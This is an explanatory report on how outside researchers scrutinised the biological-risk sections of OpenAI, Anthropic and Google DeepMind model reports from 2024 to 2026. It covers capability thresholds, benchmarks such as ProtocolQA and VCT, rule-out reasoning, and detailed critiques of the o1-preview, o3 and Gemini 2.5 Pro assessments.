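# Outside analyses of how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported biological-risk tests, 2024 to 2026

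## The tests, the thresholds and the reports

When OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind releases a new AI model, it publishes a document describing how staff trained the model, what safety tests they ran and what they concluded. OpenAI and Anthropic call this document a system card and Google DeepMind calls it a model card, but both can be called model reports. Model reports usually include a section on biological weapons. A model that can coach a student through a difficult laboratory procedure might also coach someone trying to make such a weapon, so before release the developers test how much it could help that person. Since 2024, researchers outside the companies have read these sections closely, scored them and sometimes rerun the tests. Many have doubted that the published results support the companies' conclusions. Their arguments depend on what the company promised, what a given test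 covers and what a score on it can show.

The developer writes the report on its own product and decides how much to include. In its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, its results in each area of risk and its reasons for releasing the model, but keeps the right to redact or summarise. The biology sections have grown over time. Ho and Berg (2025) noted in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that Anthropic gave the subject several paragraphs in its report on Claude 3 and more than ten pages in its report on Claude 4 about 15 months later.

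Readers care about these pages mainly because they state whether the new model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company's written safety policy requires stronger safeguards. All three companies have such a policy. A model that has not reached a threshold can be released with ordinary protections, while reaching one brings the developer real cost and delay. At OpenAI, staff compile the test results for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. A model that reaches the "High" level may not go on sale until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI has committed to halting further development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be. Anthropic's counterpart to the High safeguards is ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which includes automatic filters on conversations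 about weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one of its critical levels.

### The thresholds

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed with a beta version that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the policy research institute GovAI, reported that eleven companies had followed Anthropic and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on the same approach.

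All three policies contain some version of a novice threshold, the level at which a model could meaningfully help people with only basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic add a higher threshold, which covers help to experts or state programmes, or weapons of a new kind. The table summarises the current definitions from OpenAI's 2025 framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Anthropic's older wording comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a side-by-side comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

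| Developer | Novice threshold | Upper threshold | Changes of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that lets a person with a basic relevant background create a known biological or chemical threat | "Critical": an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model, connected to equipment, can do the whole job without a human | April 2025: OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a separate research list |
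| Anthropic | "Non-novel" weapons: significant help for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | "Novel" weapons: the model can stand in for the world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | Before February 2026: "CBRN-3", which covered all CBRN weapons and did not mention catastrophic damage. March 2025: a new "CBRN-4" for help to moderately resourced state programmes. May 2026: latest revision of the novel-weapons wording |
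| Google DeepMind | "CBRN uplift level 1": people with low to medium resources gain enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None for biology | September 2025: sharper definitions. April 2026: a new, lower "tracked" level for harm that is significant but not severe |

Ho and Berg judged in June 2025 that the novice thresholds were roughly equivalent across the three companies, as were OpenAI's and Anthropic's upper thresholds. All of these thresholds centre on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with ordinary tools such as internet search. The comparison is broadly fair, but the definitions use different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools that existed in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For its upper threshold, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. Ordinary internet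 search now returns AI-written answers, so a trial that uses it as the baseline today does not quite match any of these definitions.

None of the definitions contains a number. AI Lab Watch, a watchdog newsletter, complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High threshold doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Someone at OpenAI has to decide what counts as "meaningful" or "significant", and the company describes the final determination as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

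The policies also differ, and have changed, on who carries the burden of proof. Anthropic's first policy relied on tests fixed in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced these with a duty to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from a threshold. The spring 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* therefore allowed release under ordinary safeguards only for a model "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so doubt counted against the model. The February 2026 rewrite loosened the policy in a different way. It separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company declines to follow alone. This has little practical effect for novice-level biological risk, because Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless, but for the upper threshold the recommended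 standard is considerably higher than the one Anthropic promises to meet alone.

OpenAI's policy may change again soon. Constantin (2026), in *Openai is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a revision was under way because of hacking rather than biology. OpenAI was still using the biology levels in November, when it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) with separate sections on the tests for High and for Critical biological capability.

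### Kinds of test

No developer can ethically or legally test the thing it fears, so every test is a stand-in. Four kinds recur in the reports.

Multiple-choice benchmarks are the cheapest tests to run. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of marking them, so a company can run it on every new model and compare the results over time. In a multiple-choice benchmark, a model can often find the right answer by eliminating the wrong ones. Open-ended benchmarks ask the model to write its own answer, which a human or another model marks against a rubric. Ho and Berg counted benchmarks as around 40% of the biology tests that Anthropic reported in mid-2025, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

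In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model at length, try to get dangerous help from it and judge how accurate and useful its answers are. This catches things that a fixed list of questions misses, but the experts' opinions are hard to compare across models, particularly when a report omits their qualifications or what they were asked to decide.

Human uplift trials come closest to the wording of the thresholds. Volunteers attempt the same task, one group with internet access only and another with the model as well, and the organisers compare their scores. In the trial that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4, participants drew up plans for acquiring a weapon. The group without the model averaged 25%, and Anthropic expressed uplift as a multiple of that score, so a group that scored 50% with the model would show an uplift of two. Most such trials take place entirely on paper and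 leave out tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down, especially manual skill. Trials in a working laboratory can measure manual skill, but they take months and cost far more, and companies do not run one for each release.

OpenAI accounts for this difference in cost by starting with automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. For each test, it sets a score in advance as a warning sign. If the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence, OpenAI does slower work such as red-teaming or laboratory studies, which it calls "deep dives". Google DeepMind similarly sets "alert thresholds", meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level.

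### The main benchmarks

Four public benchmarks appear repeatedly in the outside analyses. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for biology, published ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios in 2024 as parts of LAB-Bench, a larger set. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has biology and chemistry sections. The last column below gives the expert baseline, which is the score human specialists get on the same test. A model's score is hard to interpret without it.

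| Benchmark | Size | Format | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 108 public questions | Multiple choice | About 79%, with internet access |
| Cloning Scenarios | 33 public questions | Multiple choice | 60% |
| VCT | 322 questions, often with images | Multiple response: select every correct statement | 22.1%, with internet access |
| WMDP | 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions | Multiple choice | None at first; Dev and colleagues (2025) later supplied one |

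ProtocolQA tests whether a model can correct errors planted in published laboratory procedures. Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble real laboratory errors, and point out that a real attacker could look up the correct procedure. OpenAI uses its own version, in which the model must write out its answer instead of choosing from options. The 79% expert baseline does not apply to that version, because the experts answered multiple-choice questions.

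Cloning Scenarios consists of multi-step puzzles about joining pieces of DNA, a routine job in molecular biology. It has only 33 questions, so each is worth about three percentage points, and a model at 55% and an expert at 60% are fewer than two questions apart. A score reported without a margin of error can therefore look more precise than it is.

VCT is the hardest of the four tests and the one Ho and Berg consider most informative about real risk. Each question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, and the candidate must work out what to do. The test is meant to cover knowledge that a search engine will not turn up, much of it tacit. Virologists answering questions within their own sub-specialities averaged 22.1%, partly because a candidate must tick every correct statement and no wrong one. With five statements there are 31 possible selections, so a guesser succeeds about 3% of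 the time, against 25% on an ordinary question with four options. OpenAI's o3 had reached 43.8% by the time Ho and Berg wrote. Google DeepMind has reported the test under its earlier name, VMQA.

WMDP tests textbook knowledge, and Ho and Berg compare many of its questions to a science quiz. Its purpose was to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information. It is the easiest test to run and provides the least evidence about whether a person could accomplish anything in practice.

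The developers also keep private question sets. OpenAI has used written questions that cover five stages of making a weapon, from first idea to release, and an unpublished test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model focused on the life sciences, describes a fairly typical recent mix of open-ended ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench, a test of biorisk knowledge and a multi-select virology test. Some newer sets no longer focus on novices. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which the model must predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments supplied by seven academics. Private questions have the advantage that a model's training data cannot have included them, and there are good reasons not to publish some of them, but outsiders cannot check their quality.

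### What a score can rule out

Most of the tests above are far easier than making a weapon. Developers use them because a model that cannot pass an easy test on one part of the job can hardly guide a novice through all of it. A test used this way is called a rule-out test.

An invented example shows how the reasoning works. Suppose a developer writes a quiz on laboratory planning and sets the pass mark at 70%, which is what human experts score. The developer gives it to 100 models, 20 of which could help a novice enough to cross the threshold, so each model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before the results are known. The quiz is easy enough that 19 of the 20 dangerous models pass. So do 48 of the 80 harmless ones, because knowing the answers is a small part of the work. Only one of the 33 models that fail is dangerous, so failing lowers the chance of danger from 20% to about 3%, which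 is reassuring. Passing is much weaker evidence, because 19 of the 67 models that pass are dangerous, which raises the chance only to about 28%.

If the harmless models improve until 76 of the 80 pass, the chance that a model is dangerous is 20% whether it passes or fails, the same as before the quiz. The quiz is then saturated, which means models score so high that it no longer separates them or rules anything out. A model can beat the experts before a test reaches that point. Anthropic called VCT saturated in its Claude 4 report because its model had passed the expert baseline, but Ho and Berg objected that a test on which the best score was 43.8% still had plenty of room for higher scores. Both can be right, because comparison with the experts can no longer rule out danger in a model that outscores them, while the test can still tell a stronger model from a weaker one.

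A low score is reassuring only if the model was really trying and had everything a determined user would give it. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, computing effort and extra training. If the original quiz were run carelessly, with one attempt per question and no room to reason, perhaps ten of the 20 dangerous models would fail, along with 56 of the 80 harmless ones. Ten of the 66 models that failed would then be dangerous, so a low score would lower the risk from 20% only to about 15%, rather than to 3% as before. A reader who sees only the score can't tell which way the quiz was run.

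The companies accept the principle that tests should bring out a model's full ability, but their tests have not always done so. OpenAI's policy is to test with the strongest settings and tools available, on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and to treat whatever ability it finds as a lower bound. In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, which it keeps on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. In the same month it dropped a rule that called for a sixfold safety margin between tested models and the threshold, saying that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence.

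When a model passes the easy tests, the developer can look for harder ones or assume the model has crossed the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out the novice threshold. OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT agent that July and with GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the same explanation as for ChatGPT agent, that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm but would treat it as High anyway. Outside readers have more trouble judging reports in which a company declared its model safely below a threshold.

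Outsiders have checked those declarations in several ways. Luca Righetti examined OpenAI's 2024 report on its o1-preview model test by test, and AI Lab Watch has compared the companies' claims with the evidence they publish. Other researchers have graded reports against STREAM, a checklist of what developers should disclose. Ho and Berg surveyed eight developers. SecureBio and others have run the tests themselves, sometimes with the developer's cooperation. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the testers access about three weeks before the model's release in November 2026. Some teams have recruited volunteers for trials or asked experts to forecast what a given score would mean for a real attempt.

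## A line-by-line check of OpenAI's o1-preview report

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model trained to reason at length before answering, and rated it "medium" for biological risk in its system card (OpenAI, 2024). Under OpenAI's policy at the time, "medium" meant a model could help existing experts create a known threat. "High" meant it could do the same for anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. OpenAI had rated its previous model, GPT-4o, "low" a month earlier.

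OpenAI had promised no special precautions for a model rated medium, but a high rating would have delayed the release until the company added safeguards. OpenAI explained in one sentence why it rated o1-preview below high, saying that making a biological threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

OpenAI had good evidence that the model had reached at least medium risk. It asked 44 biology experts to compare answers written by models with answers written by human specialists. The experts preferred o1-preview's answers 72.4% of the time for accuracy and 74.3% of the time for how easy the procedure would be to carry out in a laboratory. Six other experts used the model for a week, and all of them found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. But nobody carried out a procedure, so it remained unclear whether the model could also coach a beginner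 through the practical work.

In October 2024 the blog Planned Obsolescence published an analysis of OpenAI's o1-preview report by Luca Righetti, who worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy but wrote in a personal capacity. OpenAI was preparing a laboratory trial with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released o1-preview before the trial was finished and shared no early results. That left three multiple-choice tests as evidence about laboratory skill: ProtocolQA, Cloning Scenarios and a private set of questions on tacit knowledge. OpenAI described the first two as only "an early indicator" of success with laboratory tasks.

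Righetti asked whether each test was clearly easier than helping a novice and whether o1-preview clearly failed it. The claim about novices requires both to be true, because OpenAI was using these as rule-out tests, and only a clear failure on an easier task is reassuring. Later critics of other companies' reports have mostly argued the same way.

Righetti disclosed that Open Philanthropy had funded LAB-Bench, the source of both ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios. Despite this connection, he doubted that Cloning Scenarios had much to do with biological weapons.

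The table gives the scores from OpenAI's report. OpenAI tested a research copy of o1-preview without the usual safety training and a near-final version of the model it planned to launch. It asked each question 32 times and graded the most common answer. The expert scores come from FutureHouse.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview without safety training | o1-preview, near-final | o1-preview, final | Human experts |
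|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 57.4% | 74.5% | 73.1% | 81% | About 79% |
| Tacit knowledge | 66.7% | 69.1% | 66.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% | 39.4% | 36.4% | Not reported | 60% |

Righetti attributed scores of 74.5%, 69.1% and 39.4% to a near-final model, but they are the research copy's scores. The near-final model scored between one and three points lower. This error doesn't weaken his argument, because the research copy is the better guide to ability. It had less safety training, so it is less likely to lose points by refusing to answer.

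### ProtocolQA

ProtocolQA comes closest to meeting the standard in Righetti's first question. He thought its multiple-choice questions were harder than many textbook exams but still at the easy end of real laboratory work, so a clear failure would have been solid evidence that o1-preview couldn't coach a novice.

The final model scored 81%, and FutureHouse's experts had scored about 79% with the help of Google. On 108 questions, the 95% margin of error around 81% is about seven points either way, so the gap between the two scores is within the margin of error. FutureHouse had already published the expert score, but OpenAI left it out of the system card, which showed only that o1-preview beat GPT-4o. Righetti added that it was unclear whether the model had internet access during the test, as the experts did. If it hadn't, a novice who could check its answers online might do better still.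 He also noted that on BioLP-bench, a separate troubleshooting test, o1-preview had come within two points of the estimated expert score.

The table also shows that the ProtocolQA score rose eight points from the near-final model to the final one, an increase OpenAI called a "nontrivial uplift". OpenAI gave no final scores for the other two tests, so nobody outside the company can tell whether those rose too.

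One ProtocolQA score, 74.5%, doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 108, since 80 would give 74.1% and 81 would give 75.0%. The other four near-final and research scores in OpenAI's chart correspond to whole numbers. Perhaps a few answers were missing or invalid in the run that scored 74.5%. OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy, but it is too small to matter here.

### The tacit-knowledge test

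OpenAI wrote its tacit-knowledge questions with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous pathogens. The questions cover all five stages of making a weapon and are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field. A person would need to know the right researchers to answer some of them, and to have tried the procedure to answer others.

The test seems to cover the right subject for a claim about hands-on skill. Righetti guessed that it was harder than ProtocolQA, but he couldn't be sure because OpenAI had published no sample questions. He thought that if the model clearly failed, that could be decent evidence that it was no help to a novice.

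Readers can't tell from the report whether o1-preview failed, because OpenAI gave no expert baseline. Its score of 69.1% could be far below a specialist's or well above it. Righetti pointed out that difficult multiple-choice tests often contain bad questions. Only 74% of the questions in GPQA, a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, had uncontroversially correct answers, and only 43% of those in the virology part of MMLU, another popular benchmark, were free of errors. If the Gryphon questions had similar faults, 69% might already be as good as an expert could do. He also worried that the average could hide dangerous knowledge, because a model could know almost everything about one pathogen and little about another and still score in the sixties, and an attacker would care about the one it knew.

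OpenAI wrote that o1-preview had "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o, but Righetti found the 2.4-point gap pretty trivial. OpenAI didn't say how many questions the test had. If it had 100, the gap would be two or three answers, and a single score near 69% would have a margin of error of about nine points. The near-final o1-preview scored 66.7%, the same as GPT-4o. In August 2024, OpenAI's *GPT-4o* system card had reported a score of 69% for that model on what appears to be the same test, with ten attempts per question instead of 32. GPT-4o's score therefore differed between the two reports by about as much as o1-preview's reported gain.

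A defender of OpenAI could cite the flat scores as a sign that o1-preview had no more practical know-how than GPT-4o, which was already rated "low". That argument would be fair if GPT-4o's own score were known to be poor, but in September 2024 it wasn't clear from the published record whether it was.

### Cloning Scenarios

On the third test, the research copy of o1-preview scored well below the experts. It got 39.4%, about halfway between their 60% and the 20% expected from guessing.

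The trouble here is with Righetti's first question. Cloning Scenarios is a hard test. FutureHouse says experts need specialised DNA software and usually spend 10 to 60 minutes on each question. It designed the test to find out whether models can help professional biologists with new research. Some steps in making a weapon may be easier than these puzzles, and some threats need no cloning. The test also has little to do with troubleshooting or manual skill, so a model could do badly on it and still be a good coach.

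The comparison with the experts was also uneven, because they could break a problem into steps and use their software, while o1-preview had to answer in one go without it. Righetti suggested that a novice and a model working together might beat 60%. As a precedent, he cited OpenAI's written questions on biological threats. Novices had scored 20–30% on them with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help, while GPT-4o alone seemed to score close to zero in the o1-preview report. He acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the marking in between, which would weaken this comparison. The near-zero score could also be the result of refusals, since OpenAI's later reports give exactly 0% to models that decline to answer these questions.

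Better tools might have closed the gap, but when the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview DNA software in a pilot study, it found no clear effect on this test. More broadly, Righetti argued that people keep finding better ways to use a model for months after its release. For example, a Google cybersecurity team connected GPT-4 Turbo to specialised tools and raised its scores on a hacking benchmark from roughly 5–25% to 75–100%, depending on the task. Righetti thought developers should forecast such gains. Anthropic had done this for Claude 3, estimating a 30% chance that the model would trigger at least one of the company's main biological and related warning tests within three months. OpenAI's report included no such forecast.

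The number of questions is also a problem. The usual 95% margin of error for a score p on n questions is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Righetti understood the test to have 41 questions, which would give a score of 39.4% a margin of about 15 points. But 39.4% isn't a possible score on 41 questions, since 16 right answers make 39.0% and 17 make 41.5%. OpenAI states that it used 33 questions, on which 13 right answers make 39.4% and 12 make 36.4%, the near-final score. Presumably Righetti counted the whole benchmark, and OpenAI ran only the public part.

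With 33 questions, the margin of error grows to about 17 points, which puts the model's score between 23% and 56%. The experts' 60% is seven answers higher than the model's score and only just above that range. Their score also comes from a small set of questions.

Righetti had also noticed that four of OpenAI's five results were exactly 39.4%, and he wondered whether the measurement had gone wrong. The smaller question count makes this less strange, because scores can only move in steps of three percentage points. Still, if five equally able models answered independently, four or more would tie less than 1% of the time. A tie was much more likely among these models because they came from one company, answered the same questions, and had 32 attempts, which reduced the effect of luck. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether this fully explains the tie.

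He was also surprised that o1-preview did no better than GPT-4o and apparently worse than some older models from other companies, such as Claude 3.5 at about 50%. He took this as a sign that o1-preview had room to improve. That may be true, but on 33 questions the gap between o1-preview's 39.4% and 50% is only three or four answers, which could easily be due to chance.

### How far the criticism reaches

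Righetti concluded that he couldn't tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and added, "I don't know if OpenAI can tell either." ProtocolQA was easy enough that failing it would have been informative, but the model passed. The tacit-knowledge result had nothing to compare it with. The model fell short on Cloning Scenarios, but the skill tested there may not matter much to a novice. Together, these results don't support the conclusion that models can't replace laboratory skill.

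The check also doesn't show that o1-preview could guide a beginner through laboratory work, since a pass on an easy test like ProtocolQA is only weak evidence of danger. Finding out would require putting beginners in a laboratory with the model. A close reader is limited to what the company publishes. OpenAI mentioned several other tests that it had run but left out, including the biology questions from GPQA and WMDP. It is hard to see how these question sets could have supported a claim about manual skill, but an outsider can't check.

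Righetti could reasonably ask OpenAI for evidence, because OpenAI had stated flatly that its models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats". Still, the standard that a model "clearly fails a clearly easier test" may have been too strict. OpenAI's policy required it to hold back a model that had reached the high level or that it forecast would do so. The policy didn't require proof that every other model was harmless, which Righetti's standard comes close to demanding. If OpenAI had written that its tests were inconclusive and that it judged the remaining risk acceptable, the argument would have been about how much risk to accept.

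Righetti credited OpenAI's Preparedness team, which was responsible for these tests, writing that his analysis was possible only because the team had published so much and that other companies disclosed far less about their methods. The awkward result is that a company that publishes its scores and charts gets more detailed criticism than one that publishes only a paragraph of reassurance, which gives outsiders little to check.

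### The baselines OpenAI collected afterwards

By January 2025 OpenAI had filled the most obvious gap. Its *o3-mini system card* gives two expert baselines for the tacit-knowledge test. The first, 80%, is the score obtained by using the experts' most common answer to each question. The second, 63%, is the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile.

If the questions hadn't changed, o1-preview's 69.1% was better than most individual experts' scores but below the experts' pooled score. Righetti's suspicion that the model might be matching experts was therefore right if the comparison is with individuals. By that measure, GPT-4o had also matched experts, at 66.7%, while rated "low". OpenAI reported both comparisons without saying which mattered more for its threshold. The individual comparison seems more natural for a novice seeking coaching, because hardly any novice can consult a panel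 of virologists. The pooled score is still a rough guide to how high a score on these questions can go.

OpenAI had also moved to its written version of ProtocolQA and recruited 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience to set a baseline. Their median score was 42%, and OpenAI also gave a "consensus" figure of 54%. The research copy of o3-mini scored 18% and the version with safety training scored 23%, which OpenAI described as similar to o1-preview.

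On the same procedures, o1-preview had scored 81% when it could choose from a list, about level with the human score of 79%. Without the list, the human score fell to 42%, and the model got about half as many right as the median expert. Different people took the two tests, so the comparison between the human scores is rough. Much of the model's earlier success seems to have come from recognising the correct answer in the list.

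This is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, and it suggests that the company may have been right about o1-preview in September, before it had the results to support its claim. But Righetti's first question applies here too. The written version is harder than the original, and the median PhD scientist gets more than half of it wrong. A model could do poorly on it and still give a beginner substantial help, so a low score is less reassuring than a low score on the original would have been.

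The baselines are easy to mix up, partly because OpenAI has described one of them in two ways. The appendix to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest list. For that paper, OpenAI researchers tried to make the company's freely downloadable model, gpt-oss, as dangerous as they could before its release.

| Test | Expert score | What the figure means |
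|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | About 79% | FutureHouse's experts, with internet access |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 42% | Median of OpenAI's 19 scientists |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% | "Consensus" in OpenAI's o3-mini report; "80th percentile" in Wallace and colleagues |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% | 80th-percentile PhD expert |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Most common expert answer to each question |
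| Written questions on biological threats | About 20% | Approximate expert baseline |
| Cloning Scenarios | 60% | FutureHouse's experts, with DNA software |

The 54% figure is a problem because it has been described both as a consensus and as the 80th percentile. The 80th percentile is more likely, since a consensus is much harder to work out when people write their own answers than when they choose from the same options. Wallace and colleagues don't explain the change in description. It affects how to read a future result, because a model that reaches 54% would have either beaten most of the individual scientists or matched all of them working together.

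The expert score on the written threat questions has also fallen. Righetti found a score of 30–50% in the GPT-4o report, for experts with internet access, and by August 2025 the figure was about 20%. OpenAI had worked on the marking rubric in the meantime, which may explain the difference. Whatever the cause, an old model score may not be comparable with a new expert baseline.

Wallace and colleagues also introduced TroubleshootingBench, which tests something closer to the skill that OpenAI had said models lacked. Scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves that were not available online, then wrote questions about what happens when a step goes wrong. Twelve other PhD scientists set the baseline by answering 52 of these questions, and OpenAI set its warning level at their 80th percentile. TroubleshootingBench is still a written test, but it avoids two weaknesses of ProtocolQA,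 which uses published procedures and multiple-choice questions.

OpenAI's wording also changed. The January 2025 report said that models "cannot yet replace" hands-on laboratory skills. A month later, OpenAI's *deep research system card*, for an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, described the company's models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and its summary no longer included the sentence about hands-on skills. Yet scores had hardly risen on the two laboratory tests that OpenAI had kept. Deep research scored 72% with browsing on the tacit-knowledge test, three points above o1-preview, and at most 28% on the written ProtocolQA. OpenAI based the new assessment on "several" of its biology tests but did not name them. The virology troubleshooting test may be one of them, since deep research beat GPT-4o on it by 21 points.

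Five months after that, OpenAI began treating its strongest models as High without claiming proof, and it still does. In July 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied the rating to all three models in the family, including the cheapest. The tacit-knowledge test and the written ProtocolQA stayed in use after the argument they began in had ended, and both have sections in the system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*.

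Cloning Scenarios was missing from the list of biology tests by January 2025, and Wallace and colleagues later used its questions as training material for gpt-oss. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report in *LABBench2* that models have since passed the human score on it, although they repeat their earlier warning that the human score has limitations. The one clear gap that Righetti found between o1-preview and the experts has therefore closed. In the replacement test, the model must design a complete cloning procedure, which software checks from start to finish. The test has 14 tasks, so each is worth about seven percentage points.

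## The 2025 claims that models could not help novices

In April and May 2025 all three developers reported that a new model was below the novice threshold: OpenAI's o3, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Righetti had wanted to see a model clearly fail a test that was clearly easier than the real task. That standard had become harder to meet since o1-preview, because models now matched or outscored specialists on many of the usual tests.

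In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the AI Lab Watch newsletter, reviewed the companies' reports and concluded that they mostly did not support their claims. He asked developers to explain how they got from their results to their verdict and what results would have changed it, which was less than the clear failure Righetti had wanted them to show. He thought this should be easy, since it required no new tests.

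### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, in April 2025. The *o3 and o4-mini system card* reported that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had found both models below the High level in biology. It also repeated the company's February statement that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices". OpenAI expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future".

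OpenAI published results from four biology tests. Some come from a non-refusing version of the model.

| Test | o3's result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on biological threats | Non-refusing version above 20% on each of five stages; release version refused the planning questions | About 20%, by OpenAI's later figures |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions from SecureBio | Above the human average | 40% (average) |
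| ProtocolQA, written answers | Only the non-refusing version with web browsing beat the median; no version reached the higher figure | 42% (median) and 54% ("consensus") |
| Tacit knowledge | Above the lower figure, below the higher one | 63% (80th-percentile PhD) and 80% (most common expert answer) |

According to Stein-Perlman, o3 did well on the first test and matched or beat the experts on the other three. He thought such results suggested that o3 had dangerous abilities, and certainly didn't rule them out. OpenAI did not explain how it translated scores into uplift, or why a model with these scores was only on the cusp.

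His summary slightly overstates o3's performance. On ProtocolQA, most versions did worse than the median scientist. The one that did better could browse the web and may have benefited from online discussion of the published benchmark, a kind of contamination OpenAI warned about. No version matched the higher human figure on either of the last two tests. Still, the strongest version is the relevant one, because OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on ability.

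OpenAI could have argued, but did not, that a dangerous model would have to match the experts' pooled answers and that o3 had not done so. As in January, it did not choose between the two human figures.

Most of the four tests were also no longer useful for ruling anything out. GPT-4o, a much weaker model, had already beaten the human average on the virology questions. OpenAI described the written threat questions as "reaching saturation". GPT-4o and o1-preview had both beaten the 63% figure on tacit knowledge in 2024. The written version of ProtocolQA was the only test on which most versions of o3 still fell short of an ordinary specialist. If one result supported the verdict, it was probably this one, but OpenAI didn't say so.

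OpenAI had also given the American and British government AI institutes early access to test the models' biological abilities. Its report includes summaries of outside tests of autonomy, deception and hacking, but no biology findings from either institute. Ho and Berg noticed that the biology section was much shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini, although o3 was closer to the threshold.

### Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro

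Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model report. Fortune (2025) described this as an apparent breach of promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. When Google later published a short model card, Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called it "meager" in an interview with Fortune. He suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests before the launch, or that it had a policy of withholding results while a model was in "preview".

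The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) contains the biology results. Google DeepMind concluded that the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" and so had not reached the company's novice threshold.

The numbers in the report come from six multiple-choice tests: an early form of VCT, three parts of LAB-Bench and the two sections of WMDP. Google DeepMind ran each test 100 times with the answers in shuffled order and charted the average scores beside those of earlier Gemini models. The new model did better than its predecessors on all six. The chart leaves out human scores, which were available for most of the tests and which later readers of the report supplied.

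Google DeepMind presented the six tests as rule-out tests but did not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed any of them. Stein-Perlman pointed out that a reader can't tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than a human expert, thought it would be safe even if it were stronger, or both.

So the verdict must have depended on the other half of the testing, in which specialists judged the model's answers to open-ended questions. They found the answers more detailed and accurate than those of earlier models, and in places "potentially actionable". Google DeepMind didn't report how many questions it asked, how many specialists judged the answers, or how often the model got a user past a bottleneck. Some secrecy about the bottlenecks is reasonable, since a list of them would help an attacker, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of judges or how often they agreed.

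The verdict's wording is also hard to reconcile with the threshold. The definition at the time covered models that could significantly assist someone with few resources, "resulting in a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". The help didn't have to be complete or consistent, and the company acknowledged in the same passage that the model might lower barriers at several stages.

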